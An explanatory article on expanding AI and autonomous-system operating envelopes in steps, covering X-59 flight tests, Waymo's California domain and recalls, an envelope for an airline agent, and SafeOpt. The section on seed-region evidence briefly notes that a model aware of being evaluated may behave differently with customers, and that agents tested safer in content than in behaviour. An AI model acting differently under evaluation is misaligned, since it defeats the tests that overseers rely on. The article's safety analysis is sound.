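# Deploying AI by expanding a certified operating envelope step by step

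## What it means to expand an operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the people responsible for a system permit it to run. For an aircraft, these are mostly speeds, altitudes and loads. For a driverless taxi, they include streets, weather and hours of the day. For an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools), they might include which tools it can use and who checks its work. Expanding the envelope, a practice that comes from flight testing, means starting the system in a small part of the conditions its developers eventually want, gathering evidence there, and permitting more conditions as the evidence comes in.

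One example is the X-59, an experimental jet that NASA and Lockheed Martin built to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. It first flew in October 2025. *NASA's X-59 Prepares for Second Flight* (NASA, 2026) describes the plan for the next flight. The pilot would return to about 230 mph at 12,000 feet, the team would check that everything worked, and only then would the aircraft go on to 260 mph at 20,000 feet. It would work up in steps to the eventual target of about 925 mph at 55,000 feet.

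A *verified region* is the set of conditions for which evidence supports the claim that the system is safe enough. After one flight, the X-59's verified region covered at best the conditions the pilot had just flown in and others close to them. The *seed region* is the first verified region, which developers have to justify before any operation in the field. For an aircraft, they use computer models, wind tunnels and ground tests. An *expansion step* is one enlargement of the envelope, such as going from 230 to 260 mph. Steps can also enlarge the scale of operation, the group of users or the system's permissions. A *contraction* is a withdrawal to a smaller envelope after bad evidence or after something has changed.

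A *certified envelope* is a verified region that a responsible authority, inside or outside the developer, has approved for use. It is often smaller than the region the testers have explored. Under US rule 25.1505, which the FAA's *Topic 31 VDF/MDF vs. VD/MD Recommendation Report* summarises, an airliner's maximum operating speed must be a set margin below the dive speed that testers demonstrated in flight. Kitplanes' *The Envelope, Please* similarly advises amateur aircraft builders to test beyond the conditions in which they plan to carry passengers, then stay within the limits they have tested. Some official approvals do not certify an envelope. *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 QueSST After Acceptance Review* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that NASA took ownership of the X-59 on 18 November 2026 after an acceptance review, but that review was a step in closing out Lockheed Martin's contract and did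 not determine how fast anyone may fly the aircraft.

### Why developers do not simply test everything first

An operating envelope covers too many situations for anyone to test them all. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes this point about automated driving, where developers write down an operational design domain, a list of the roads, weather and other conditions for which they designed the system. The list sets a boundary, but no one can enumerate every situation that might arise inside it, so testers aim to cover the essential scenarios and accept that they will miss others.

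Systems that learn from data make this harder. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that no developer can collect every camera image with every set of laser range measurements. Safety therefore depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the right response to an input between two training examples lies between the right responses to those examples, and that the system will produce it. Learned components can violate this assumption in ways their developers do not expect. In one case, a classifier that seemed to tell bears from dogs was relying heavily on snow in the background.

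More testing before deployment cannot supply evidence that does not exist until the system operates. For example, a novelty detector should raise an alarm when a vehicle meets an object unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can hold back some unfamiliar objects and count how many the detector catches. The resulting error rate is valid only if those objects are representative of the novelties the vehicle will meet later, and the National Academies committee concluded that developers cannot check this before deployment. The committee also stressed that a system can meet novelty while staying inside its operating envelope. A new type of vehicle, for instance, can appear on an approved road in approved weather.

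If some of the evidence comes only from operation, then at each step somebody runs the system before its safety at that step is fully established. Expanding in steps limits the consequences of a wrong prediction but does not remove this exposure. IO-Aero's *Flight Test* (2023), which draws on experience at NASA, explains that test points start in the most benign conditions possible so that the team finds bugs where they are easiest to deal with.

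### The cycle

Envelope expansion is a repeated cycle. The team describes the current envelope and the evidence for it, chooses the next test point (one specified condition under which to run and measure the system), runs the test, and judges the result. The team then expands the envelope, leaves it unchanged, or contracts it.

The X-59 flight campaign is an example of envelope expansion. Jim Less, who piloted the second flight, described increasing speed and altitude "in small, measured chunks". According to IO-Aero, NASA required pilots to fly every test point in a simulator first, which let them practise failures on the ground. A second aircraft flew alongside the X-59 to observe it, and strain gauges recorded the forces on its structure. *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Builds Momentum Through 25th Flight* (NASA, 2026) describes a "real-time digital twin" that compares flight data with simulated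 predictions. Between flights, pilots, engineers and maintenance staff reviewed the data and made refinements, including small changes to the control software.

In the judging stage, engineers rely more on how well the measurements match the predictions than on whether the aircraft landed safely. Suppose an aircraft lands safely, but its wing loads were twice what the model predicted. The team has lost its main reason to think that the next point is safe. If the loads match, engineers have somewhat better grounds for trusting the model a little further out, but they are still extrapolating beyond the conditions that produced the evidence. Small steps keep the extrapolation short, which matters most near hazards such as flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy a wing.

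The X-59 had to hold almost at once. On 20 March 2026, several minutes into the second flight, the pilot, Less, saw a cockpit warning, and he landed nine minutes after takeoff. NASA (2026) reports in *NASA's X-59 Experimental Supersonic Aircraft Makes Second Flight* that investigators found the warning was false because someone had installed the indicator's instrumentation incorrectly. The team fixed it before the third flight. Landing was still the right call, since the procedure did not depend on the pilot working out in the air whether the warning was genuine, and caution only cut one flight short.

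An operating envelope can also contract. When ice forms on an aircraft, for example, speeds and manoeuvres that were safe an hour earlier can become dangerous. *Sample records for flight test envelope*, a collection of research abstracts, describes a prototype called ICEPro that estimates in flight how far ice has degraded the aircraft and shows the pilot the reduced limits.

An operating envelope need not expand steadily outward. By 28 April the X-59 had made nine flights and reached about Mach 0.95, or 95 per cent of the speed of sound (Lockheed Martin, *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion*, 2026). The team then turned to lower and slower flight, and in late May it reviewed its progress before going supersonic (NASA, *NASA's X-59 Prepares for First Supersonic Flight*, 2026). The aircraft first flew supersonic on 5 June (Hatfield, *NASA's X-59 Aircraft Flies Supersonic for First Time*,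 2026). One week later it reached its target of Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Cameron, *NASA's experimental quiet supersonic plane passes another critical milestone*, 2026), but top speed alone would overstate how much of the expansion was complete.

A verified region has an interior and several edges. A safe flight at the fastest point is little evidence of safety at the slowest one, where an aircraft can stall. Much of the work over the summer went into filling in the rest of the envelope, including its "low and slow" end, and the 25th flight, on 21 August, reached only Mach 1.2.

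### Three kinds of step

Raising an aircraft's speed is a step into new conditions. An envelope can also grow when a system operates more in the same conditions, with more vehicles, users or hours. Developers also sometimes return a system to the same conditions after changing it, through a repair, a software update or retraining. These last two kinds of step need their own evidence too, even though they seem less risky because the list of permitted conditions hasn't changed.

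More operation can expose rare faults even when conditions stay the same. The X-59's nine flights up to late April totalled ten hours. A fault that strikes at random about once in every 1,000 flight hours would have had about a 1 per cent chance of appearing in that time, so a clean record would have been almost no evidence against it. A fleet of 100 such aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year in exactly the conditions already tested, would meet the fault about 100 times a year. Tests that reach new conditions are good at exposing failures that happen every time the system enters those conditions, but poor at exposing rare failures, which dominate once operation scales up.

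A driverless car's record on dry roads, however long, is evidence of how often it fails on dry roads but does not show what it will do in snow. The National Academies committee explains that a learned system's performance drops when it enters a part of its domain that the training data covered poorly.

Strictly speaking, changing a system shrinks its verified region, because the old evidence was about the old system. The developers then have to verify the lost region again. The X-59 team acted as if it held this view. After the first flight, workers removed the engine, part of the tail and more than 70 panels for inspection, and the aircraft received software upgrades. NASA therefore planned to begin the second flight at a condition from the first, to make sure that the aircraft still performed as expected.

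How much of the old evidence remains valid after a change depends on how well engineers can trace the change's effects. They can work out which loads pass through a panel, but retraining a neural network may alter its responses to inputs unrelated to the reason for retraining. The committee's report notes that formal verification does not scale to large networks, so developers have to rely on testing. But the same report also holds that systems in open-ended environments must keep adapting, which means developers should detect novelties, collect data on them, retrain the system and modify its controls. Expanding a learned system's envelope will therefore often change the system itself, and developers will have to show again that it handles the old types of vehicle as well as the new one.

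Using a system more can also expose it to new conditions without anyone intending it. Statistical learning tends to produce more errors on rare cases in exchange for fewer on common ones. The committee's example is a medical imaging system that developers train on patients at a university hospital and then install at a hospital serving a different population, such as military veterans or rural patients. Every case at the second hospital might fall within the written envelope, but cases that were rare at the first may be common there, which would raise the error rate. A developer who adds users should therefore check whether they resemble the existing ones before assuming that the conditions are unchanged.

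Evidence can sometimes carry over to new conditions, but someone has to argue for the transfer. *Safe-SDL* (2026), which concerns laboratories where AI systems plan and run experiments, suggests that a system experienced with one class of chemical reactions might transfer safety knowledge to a related class. Developers could then establish suitable safety limits for that class faster than for an entirely new one. The paper presents this as a direction for research and leaves open, among other things, when such a transfer would be valid.

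### O'Connor's proposal for AI

In December 2023, Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former Air Force flight test engineer, proposed applying flight-test practice to AI in *The Right Stuff for AI*. He wanted AI developers to adopt design standards that take account of the human operator, to test systems on realistic tasks, and to expand the envelope of safe performance systematically.

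O'Connor describes how flight testers start in the "heart of the envelope", the conditions in which they are most confident in the design and the models. A new aircraft first taxis, slowly and then fast. Its first flight is often just a takeoff, a short trip around the landing pattern and a landing. Testers then move step by step into more demanding conditions until they reach the limits of the design, and the results determine what ordinary pilots may do. For AI, O'Connor recommends an envelope that limits both where people should use the system and how it may behave. Software could enforce those limits, or at least alert an operator when the system crosses them. He says developers must keep retesting the limits, and the assumptions behind them, as the system and its surroundings change.

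He concedes that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and that it may keep moving if the system keeps learning. The same input can produce different outputs for opaque reasons, so undesired behaviour can occur well inside the approved limits. He calls testing every use and every method of abuse "a virtually infinite task". He does not claim to know whether AI is hard to analyse by nature, or only because the field lacks good instruments and the decades of experience that aviation has. He also grants that software companies tolerate far more risk than flight testers do, partly because they can fix software quickly and partly because software failures had rarely killed anyone as of 2023.

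O'Connor's article is an opinion piece and reports no trial of the method on an AI system. Of his concessions, the one about dimensions probably weakens the analogy most. "Slightly faster" has a clear meaning for an aircraft because speed is a single number, and engineers have good physical models of what happens as it rises. It is much less clear what would count as a slightly harder conversation or a slightly riskier software task, and it is an open question whether language models have a usable equivalent to speed. Without such a measure, a developer cannot tell a small step from a large one.

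That makes it important to follow O'Connor's advice to define the envelope, which AI assessors have mostly not done. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that most algorithmic assessments audit general properties of a system without considering the envelope in which it will operate. Its designers and deployers then cannot know under which conditions it stops behaving as they intended.

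## Writing down the envelope and justifying the first region

An operating envelope is useful only if someone can tell, while the system is running, whether the system is still inside it. To write one, developers choose the variables that matter, set limits on them and on their combinations, decide how to measure each one during operation, and specify what should happen when the system reaches a limit.

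Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, explain how to write down the envelope for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. Their variables include outside conditions such as wind, the aircraft's speed and altitude, and the system's health, such as whether a sensor has failed. Their worked example is a learned component for use during takeoff. Its envelope covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. On a chart of speed against altitude, the envelope is an irregular pentagon rather than a rectangle, because some combinations of individually allowed speeds and altitudes fall outside it.

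Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. If the designers meant the component to serve these aircraft, they have left out a requirement and will discover this only in operation. In the same example, the designers have too little takeoff data from below sea level, so they restrict the learned model to sea level and above. They have no evidence that the model is safe below that, which is enough to justify the limit even though they know of no particular danger.

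Designers can also leave a whole variable out of the envelope's description. Kaakai and colleagues attribute most of the novelty that a system encounters inside its envelope to such omissions, and a monitor that checks only the listed variables will miss that novelty.

Writing an envelope's limits as numbers with units lets software compare them with current sensor readings. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) gives every attribute of an envelope both a unit and a constraint. The international standard ISO 34503 grades rain in millimetres per hour, as *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) shows. But the sensor readings can be wrong. In one of Kaakai and colleagues' examples, a data error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet, which is outside the envelope, into 2,000 feet, which is inside.

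### Waymo's statement for California

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US cities, has to describe its operational design domain to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the DMV decides whether the vehicles pose an unreasonable risk on the road, and Waymo needs its approval before enlarging the operating area. The Commission reviews the plan for keeping passengers safe. The DMV approved the latest in a series of expansions on 21 November 2025, and the Commission approved the matching passenger plan on 14 August 2026.

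Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* lists the conditions. The vehicles can drive at any hour and under any speed limit, on freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways. Waymo allows driverless operation in all rain and fog, and excludes it only when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation" on the road. A shaded map shows the area, and Waymo (2026) named San Diego and Sacramento among the additions in its letter requesting approval. The same conditions apply to both of Waymo's vehicles, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai.

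The map and the vehicle list are precise, but the other entries are either unlimited or have no number. Waymo gives no maximum rainfall, minimum visibility in fog or depth of standing water, and does not define "widespread". "All speed limits" describes the roads and does not limit how fast the vehicle can go in a given condition.

In an entry on "dynamic operating parameters", Waymo says it may restrict some or all of its vehicles at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather, but it does not list these working limits. If a vehicle meets conditions outside the parameters in force at the time, the driving software is supposed to be able to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop.

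There is a good argument for leaving the detail to the company. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes an empty Waymo that reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The vehicle detected the water and slowed down, but kept going. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which its vehicles might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. It might have acted more slowly if it had needed a regulator's approval each time it shrank the envelope. But an outsider reading the California statement could not have known that the envelope had shrunk, or whether a given vehicle was inside it.

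The flood hazard also involved a combination of conditions. Waymo's statement permits all rain in one entry and all speed limits in another, but has no entry for the two together. Even the April restrictions concerned higher-speed roads. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several vehicles could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, and that Waymo paused its service in the city.

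The statement does not mention construction zones, although they are common on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo vehicles drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, but its vehicles entered construction zones again. The DMV barred the company from California freeways from 11 November, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, so the statement's freeway entry is no longer valid. Before the vehicles can return, Waymo must prove that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. A more detailed statement could have named both conditions from the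 start.

European regulators have more say over the weather in which a driverless vehicle may operate. According to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 makes environmental restrictions part of the domain that authorities approve, and requires a vehicle that reaches the boundary to carry out a manoeuvre to minimise risk.

### An envelope for a language-model agent

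In March 2023, Heidy Khlaaf proposed extending operational design domains to AI systems generally in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle for every use. In her view, assessors should likewise evaluate a general model separately for each intended application, instead of trying to cover all conceivable tasks.

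Khlaaf's taxonomy has five categories: the application, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system through which harm could arise, such as training data or an interface), legally protected characteristics, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through the combinations and record the hazards they find. One of her entries is for a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresented some groups. The application is human health, the vector is training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the potential effect is a missed cancer in a patient whose skin is not white.

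This is a good way to find hazards, but it produces categories rather than limits. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods to future work. The taxonomy also has no entry for how long a system can run unsupervised, which matters more for agents now than it did in 2023.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an envelope for agents. It separates whether an agent may act at all in the current situation from how much freedom it gets. It represents that freedom as a triple, (L, Π, H), which depends on the situation. L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest the agent can run before a checkpoint. In the paper's example, a care robot is told to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor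 to another is dim, so the robot can use it only below a set speed. This is a position paper, and its architecture is a sketch.

A narrow agent is the easiest place to start. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes airline support agents that can look up tickets or issue refunds but cannot reach the internet or run arbitrary code. An envelope for a hypothetical agent of this kind might look like this.

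| Entry | Initial limit | Can software measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adult customers asking about their own booking | Partly: it can check the account, but not who is typing |
| Tasks | Changing, cancelling or refunding a booking | Partly: a second model classifies requests and sometimes errs |
| Tools | Ticket lookup, rebooking and refund | Yes |
| Permissions | Refunds of up to $200 each | Yes |
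| Unattended work | Ten tool calls, then a check by staff | Yes |
| Copies | 20 running at once | Yes |
| Hostile input | No attempts to trick the agent | Poorly |

The entries that software can measure exactly are limits on what the agent can do. They bound the damage, provided someone works out what they allow in combination. Twenty copies of the agent that each make ten $200 refunds between checks could pay out $40,000, so the airline probably also wants a cap on the total.

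Software is bad at measuring the envelope entries that describe the agent's situation, and those entries determine whether the test evidence applies. If testers tried the agent only on honest customers, its record is weak evidence of how it will handle a fraudster, and software will have trouble detecting one because fraudsters hide their intent.

At the edge of the envelope, the agent should stop and hand the customer to a staff member. Stopping has to be safe too. Waymo's stranded vehicles blocked traffic, and an agent that stops after cancelling the old flight but before booking the new one leaves the customer without a seat. The airline could avoid this by having the agent reserve the new seat first, or by making the exchange a single operation that either completes or leaves the original booking unchanged.

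### Why the list of conditions is not enough

Suppose the airline's agent mishandles 1 in 10,000 simple rebookings and 1 in 100 disputed refunds. Both tasks are on the permitted list. The agent's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs.

If 99 per cent of requests are simple rebookings and 1 per cent are disputed refunds, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2 per 10,000 requests. If a storm then grounds the airline's flights and disputed refunds rise to 20 per cent of requests, the rate becomes 0.80 × 0.0001 + 0.20 × 0.01, or about 21 per 10,000. The agent now fails about ten times as often, even though it has not changed or left its envelope.

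The specification should include the usage distribution, or how often each condition occurs in actual use. Kaakai and colleagues include it where relevant, alongside the variables and their ranges. Waymo's statement leaves out the distribution, so it would cover both a fleet that spends 1 per cent of its time in heavy rain and one that spends 20 per cent.

The distribution also affects what a test can reveal. A trial of 10,000 requests in the original mix would include only about 100 disputed refunds. If the agent fails on 1 in 100 disputed refunds, there is a 37 per cent chance that the trial would include none of those failures. Testers concerned about disputed refunds should try more of them than customers normally send, then reweight the results to estimate the overall failure rate in ordinary use. Once the agent is running, the airline can monitor the mix and send disputed refunds to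 staff if their share rises above the level it assumed.

### Deriving an envelope from data

Experts can usually state the range of each variable, but they find it much harder to say how the variables constrain one another. In January 2026, researchers at the German Aerospace Center proposed deriving the envelope from recorded data instead. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded in-domain condition as a point, xᵢ, in a space with one dimension per variable. They place a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each point:

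αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The value is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets how quickly it falls along each dimension. Points with close neighbours get wide bumps that bridge the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. The method then combines all N bumps into one score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

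If two recorded points each give a new condition a score of 0.6 and the rest give it 0, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. A condition counts as inside the envelope if its score reaches a threshold, which the researchers set using recorded data they held back. If they also have examples of conditions known to be outside, they shrink the bumps nearest to those examples until the scores there are low enough.

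The method was tested on two versions of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true envelopes were already known. The test of the vertical version used 622,110 recorded points. More than 99 per cent of the test conditions that the method admitted were inside the known envelope. But at the calibrated threshold, it admitted only 59 per cent of the vertical test conditions that belonged inside, and 46 per cent of the horizontal ones, because the recorded points did not cover large parts of the envelope. For a team that plans to expand step by step, leaving out conditions that belong inside the envelope is a better error than admitting ones that don't.

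The obvious alternative is to draw the smallest convex shape around all the data, but this fills in any holes. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data, the convex shape wrongly included 55 per cent of the points they tested there. The kernels included 4 per cent, and about 0.5 per cent after the researchers supplied examples from the region as exclusions.

The method finds where the data are dense without checking whether the system is safe there. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that an unsafe condition that appears in the recordings stays inside the envelope. The method also merges repeated observations before it draws the boundary, so the boundary doesn't show how often each condition occurs in use. Finally, the method needs numerical variables, such as altitude. Customer complaints would have to be converted into numbers, which would again raise the problem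 of deciding which ones are close together.

### Evidence for the seed region

Before a system first operates in the field, developers have evidence from analysis, simulation, ground tests and, for AI models, pre-release evaluations. None of this is operational experience, and when developers later count failure-free hours, they still have to decide how much prior confidence the earlier evidence justifies.

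Analysis works best on the parts of a system that people designed explicitly. If the refund tool rejects any amount over $200, engineers can show that the agent cannot exceed the limit through that tool, whatever the model writes. They cannot similarly show that the model will choose the right customer to refund. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns, not what it learns. Analysis of the explicit parts can also mislead if it rests on a false assumption, such as that the refund tool is the only route to the payment system.

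Simulation lets developers try dangerous or rare conditions easily, but it contains only what they thought to include. A simulated freeway without construction zones will produce no failures in construction zones. Developers can also replay old conversations, but once the agent gives an answer that the human clerk did not, the recording no longer shows how the customer would have responded.

Ground tests use the real system in a controlled setting. Waymo runs trials on closed courses, then tests in phases on public roads. The airline could connect its agent to a copy of the reservation system, or have it draft actions for staff to approve. But supervision can distort the evidence. Waymo's trained drivers can take over whenever they choose, and they are more likely to do so in atypical traffic, so supervised driving yields the least evidence about the system's unaided behaviour in the situations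 where that evidence is most needed. A Waymo spokesperson told Paoletto that the vehicles had driven on California highways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025. The construction-zone recall came within eight months, so years of testing had not prevented the problem, whether or not the drivers' interventions had helped to hide it.

Pre-release evaluations put a model through a fixed set of tasks and score the results. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* recommends testing at and beyond the edges of the intended domain to find where performance drops. It also warns that testers can miss critical edge cases and that results may not carry over to new situations. An evaluation can also measure the wrong thing. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSafetyBench, a test of sixteen popular agents, which scored them at 68 per cent for safe content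 but only 30 per cent for safe behaviour. Checking only what the agents wrote would have greatly overstated how safely they acted. And if a model can tell that it is being evaluated, it may behave differently with customers.

Because the methods have different weaknesses, agreement between them is stronger evidence than a large number of results from any one. But they can all miss the same condition. If nobody thought of construction zones, the analysis, the simulator and the test course will all omit them. Developers can partly compensate by choosing a seed region in which an unforeseen failure would do little harm. For the airline, that probably means having staff approve every change before it takes effect and leaving the $200 refund limit for a later step.

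## Choosing the next point to try with algorithms that grow a safe set

Once developers have justified a seed region, they have to choose the next condition to try. It should very probably be safe, and trying it should reveal something about conditions further out. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm for making this choice. One of the paper's motivating cases is a device that stimulates the spinal cord of paralysed patients. Doctors can choose among many stimulation patterns, some of them painful. Similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so doctors can start with patterns they know are safe and work outwards.

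### How SafeOpt works

Suppose engineers choose from a finite set of options, D. An option x could be a speed, a controller setting or a medical treatment. It has an unknown score, f(x), and is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold, h. When the engineers try x, they observe y = f(x) + n, where n is measurement noise. They start with a seed set, S₀, of options they know are safe. They want to find the option with the highest score without trying an unsafe one.

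SafeOpt predicts the scores of untried options with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a mean, μ(x), and a standard deviation, σ(x). The engineers supply a kernel, k(x, x'), which specifies how closely related the scores at x and x' are. A common choice for a single variable is

k(x, x') = exp(−(x − x')² / 2l²)

where l, the length scale, is roughly how far one can move before the score changes a lot. Suppose the engineers have made one noise-free measurement, y, at the point x₀, and that before it they expected scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The model then predicts

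μ(x) = k(x, x₀) × y and σ(x) = √(1 − k(x, x₀)²)

The uncertainty is zero at x₀ and rises towards 1 with distance. From these predictions, SafeOpt computes a lower bound, ℓ(x) = μ(x) − βσ(x), and an upper bound, u(x) = μ(x) + βσ(x). A larger β widens the bounds and makes the algorithm more cautious. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds it has found so far.

To extend safety from one option to another, SafeOpt also needs a limit on how fast the score can change. The engineers supply a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that the scores at x and x' never differ by more than L × d(x, x'), where d(x, x') is the distance between the two options. SafeOpt admits a new option x' to the safe set if, for some x already in the set,

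ℓ(x) − L × d(x, x') ≥ h

In other words, x' is safe even if the score at x is as low as the data allow and then falls as steeply as L allows.

SafeOpt next chooses an option to try from two groups within the safe set. The possible optima are options whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set, so any of them might be the best. The "expanders" are options that might enlarge the set. An option x is an expander if a result equal to its upper bound would admit at least one new option, which means that u(x) − L × d(x, x') ≥ h for some x' outside the set. SafeOpt tries the option in either group with the widest gap between its bounds, u(x) − ℓ(x), then updates the model and repeats the process.

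### An example in one dimension

Suppose there is a single variable, such as a dial setting, with h = 0, L = 2 and a lower bound of 0.6 at x = 0. SafeOpt admits every x' for which 0.6 − 2 × d(x, x') ≥ 0, which means every point up to 0.3 away. In the worst case, the score falls by 2 per unit of distance and reaches 0 at x = 0.3.

If the true L is 4, the score at 0.3 could be as low as 0.6 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.6, far below the threshold. Only points up to 0.15 away were certain to be safe. The engineers cannot detect this from the calculation, because they supplied L themselves.

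Suppose that L = 2 is a valid limit, but the score falls more slowly, as f(x) = 0.6 − x, so the true boundary is at x = 0.6. If measurements are noise-free, the engineers' first step takes them to x = 0.3. The score there is 0.3, which admits points up to 0.15 further away. If they keep testing at the edge of the safe set, the next trials are at 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625. Each step is half as long as the one before, because step length is proportional to the remaining safety margin, so the trials approach 0.6 but never reach it. If noise keeps the lower bound 0.1 below the true score, the expansion stops at x = 0.5. Flight testers also take shorter steps near a limit such as flutter, but here the admission rule shortens the steps automatically.

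Overestimating L is safe but slow. With L = 12, the first step would be only 0.05. If the dial's settings were 0.1 apart, SafeOpt could not admit even the nearest one, and the expansion would never start.

### The guarantee and the gaps it cannot cross

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every option SafeOpt tries is safe and, after a finite number of trials, it finds an option whose score is within a chosen tolerance, ε, of the best it could safely reach. The user chooses the failure probability, δ. Because it covers the whole run, this guarantee is stronger than one for each trial separately.

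The proof requires that the seed options really are safe, that L is a valid limit, and that the noise never exceeds a known size. It also requires a number B that limits the complexity of f. Mathematicians measure this complexity with the norm of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is the collection of functions that can be built by adding up copies of the kernel with different weights. A function that wiggles much faster than the kernel suggests has a large norm, or lies outside the collection altogether. Given B, the theorem sets the multiplier for trial t by the formula

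β² = 2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)

where γ is the most information that t trials could provide about f. This formula is extremely cautious. Even with B = 1, γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, it gives β ≈ 314 at the tenth trial, so the bounds would lie 314 standard deviations either side of the mean. People who implement SafeOpt usually replace the formula with a small constant such as 2.

The guarantee of a near-best option covers only the options that SafeOpt can safely reach from the seed set. Sui and colleagues define these by starting with the seed set, adding every option that the admission rule would allow if the scores in the set were known to within ε, and repeating until there is nothing left to add. Suppose the scores in the example are positive from x = 0 to 0.6, negative from 0.6 to 1, and positive again beyond 1, with the highest score at 1.2. SafeOpt can step at most (f(x) − h) / L from a safe point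 x, and if L is valid, the nearest unsafe point is at least that far away. SafeOpt therefore can't jump over the unsafe stretch and never finds the best option. *BOATS* (2024), which applies the algorithm to controlling thermoacoustic systems, notes the same problem when the safe options form separate islands. To use SafeOpt on a second island, engineers would have to justify a second seed there with other evidence.

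### Trials on spinal stimulation and a quadrotor

Sui and colleagues tested the spinal application on recordings of 351 stimulations, using 126 different electrode configurations, in rats with spinal cord injuries. Four numbers gave the positions of the two electrodes in each configuration. The score was the leg muscle activity that a stimulation produced, and the algorithm had to avoid configurations whose response fell below a threshold. Over 300 rounds, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable configurations. GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest upper bound and ignores safety, soon chose an unsafe configuration.

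This was easier than treating a patient. The researchers fitted the kernel to the recordings, so SafeOpt started with an estimate of smoothness that a doctor would not have for a new patient. The test was also retrospective, so SafeOpt's choices did not affect which stimulations the animals received. In a second test, on 943 people's ratings of 1,682 films, SafeOpt had to avoid recommending films that a user would rate below average, and it made very few mistakes.

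*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) reports the first trial on a real robot. The researchers used a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small commercial drone with four rotors, and tuned two gains, which are numbers that determine how the drone corrects its position and speed. In each experiment the drone had to move one metre, and the researchers scored its accuracy and control effort over five seconds. They treated a low score as unsafe because an unstable drone scores very badly.

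The two gains could take 10,000 combinations, including some that the researchers knew would crash the drone. SafeOpt started from a pair that was stable but performed poorly. It tried similar pairs first, then more widely spaced ones to expand the safe set, and finally focused on the most promising area. After 30 experiments, it had found gains that moved the drone quickly and smoothly, and none of the 30 had scored below the threshold. An ordinary optimiser would have started with the pair the model was most uncertain about, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

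The researchers could not set the threshold equal to the starting controller's performance, because the starting gains would then have had no safety margin and the algorithm could not have certified any neighbours. Likewise, any team that uses this kind of rule cannot expand its seed region if that region only just meets the safety requirement.

Berkenkamp and colleagues also dropped L, which they considered one more number to tune, and admitted an option whenever the model's lower bound was above the threshold. They set β to 2. In the one-dimensional example, with a noise-free score of 0.6 at x = 0 and l = 1, this rule admits points up to 0.29 away, almost the same as with L = 2. With β = 4 the limit would be 0.15, and with β = 314 only 0.002. The choice of β therefore strongly affects both speed and safety. So does the length scale, since a value four times too long would let the algorithm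 step four times too far.

Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig later acknowledged in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure at each trial instead of over the whole run. Under the model, an option whose lower bound is exactly at the threshold with β = 2 has about a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials of such options would have about a 50 per cent chance of including at least one unsafe option. Most of the drone's trials were probably further inside the safe set, but one run of 30 trials without a failure is weak evidence about the failure rate.

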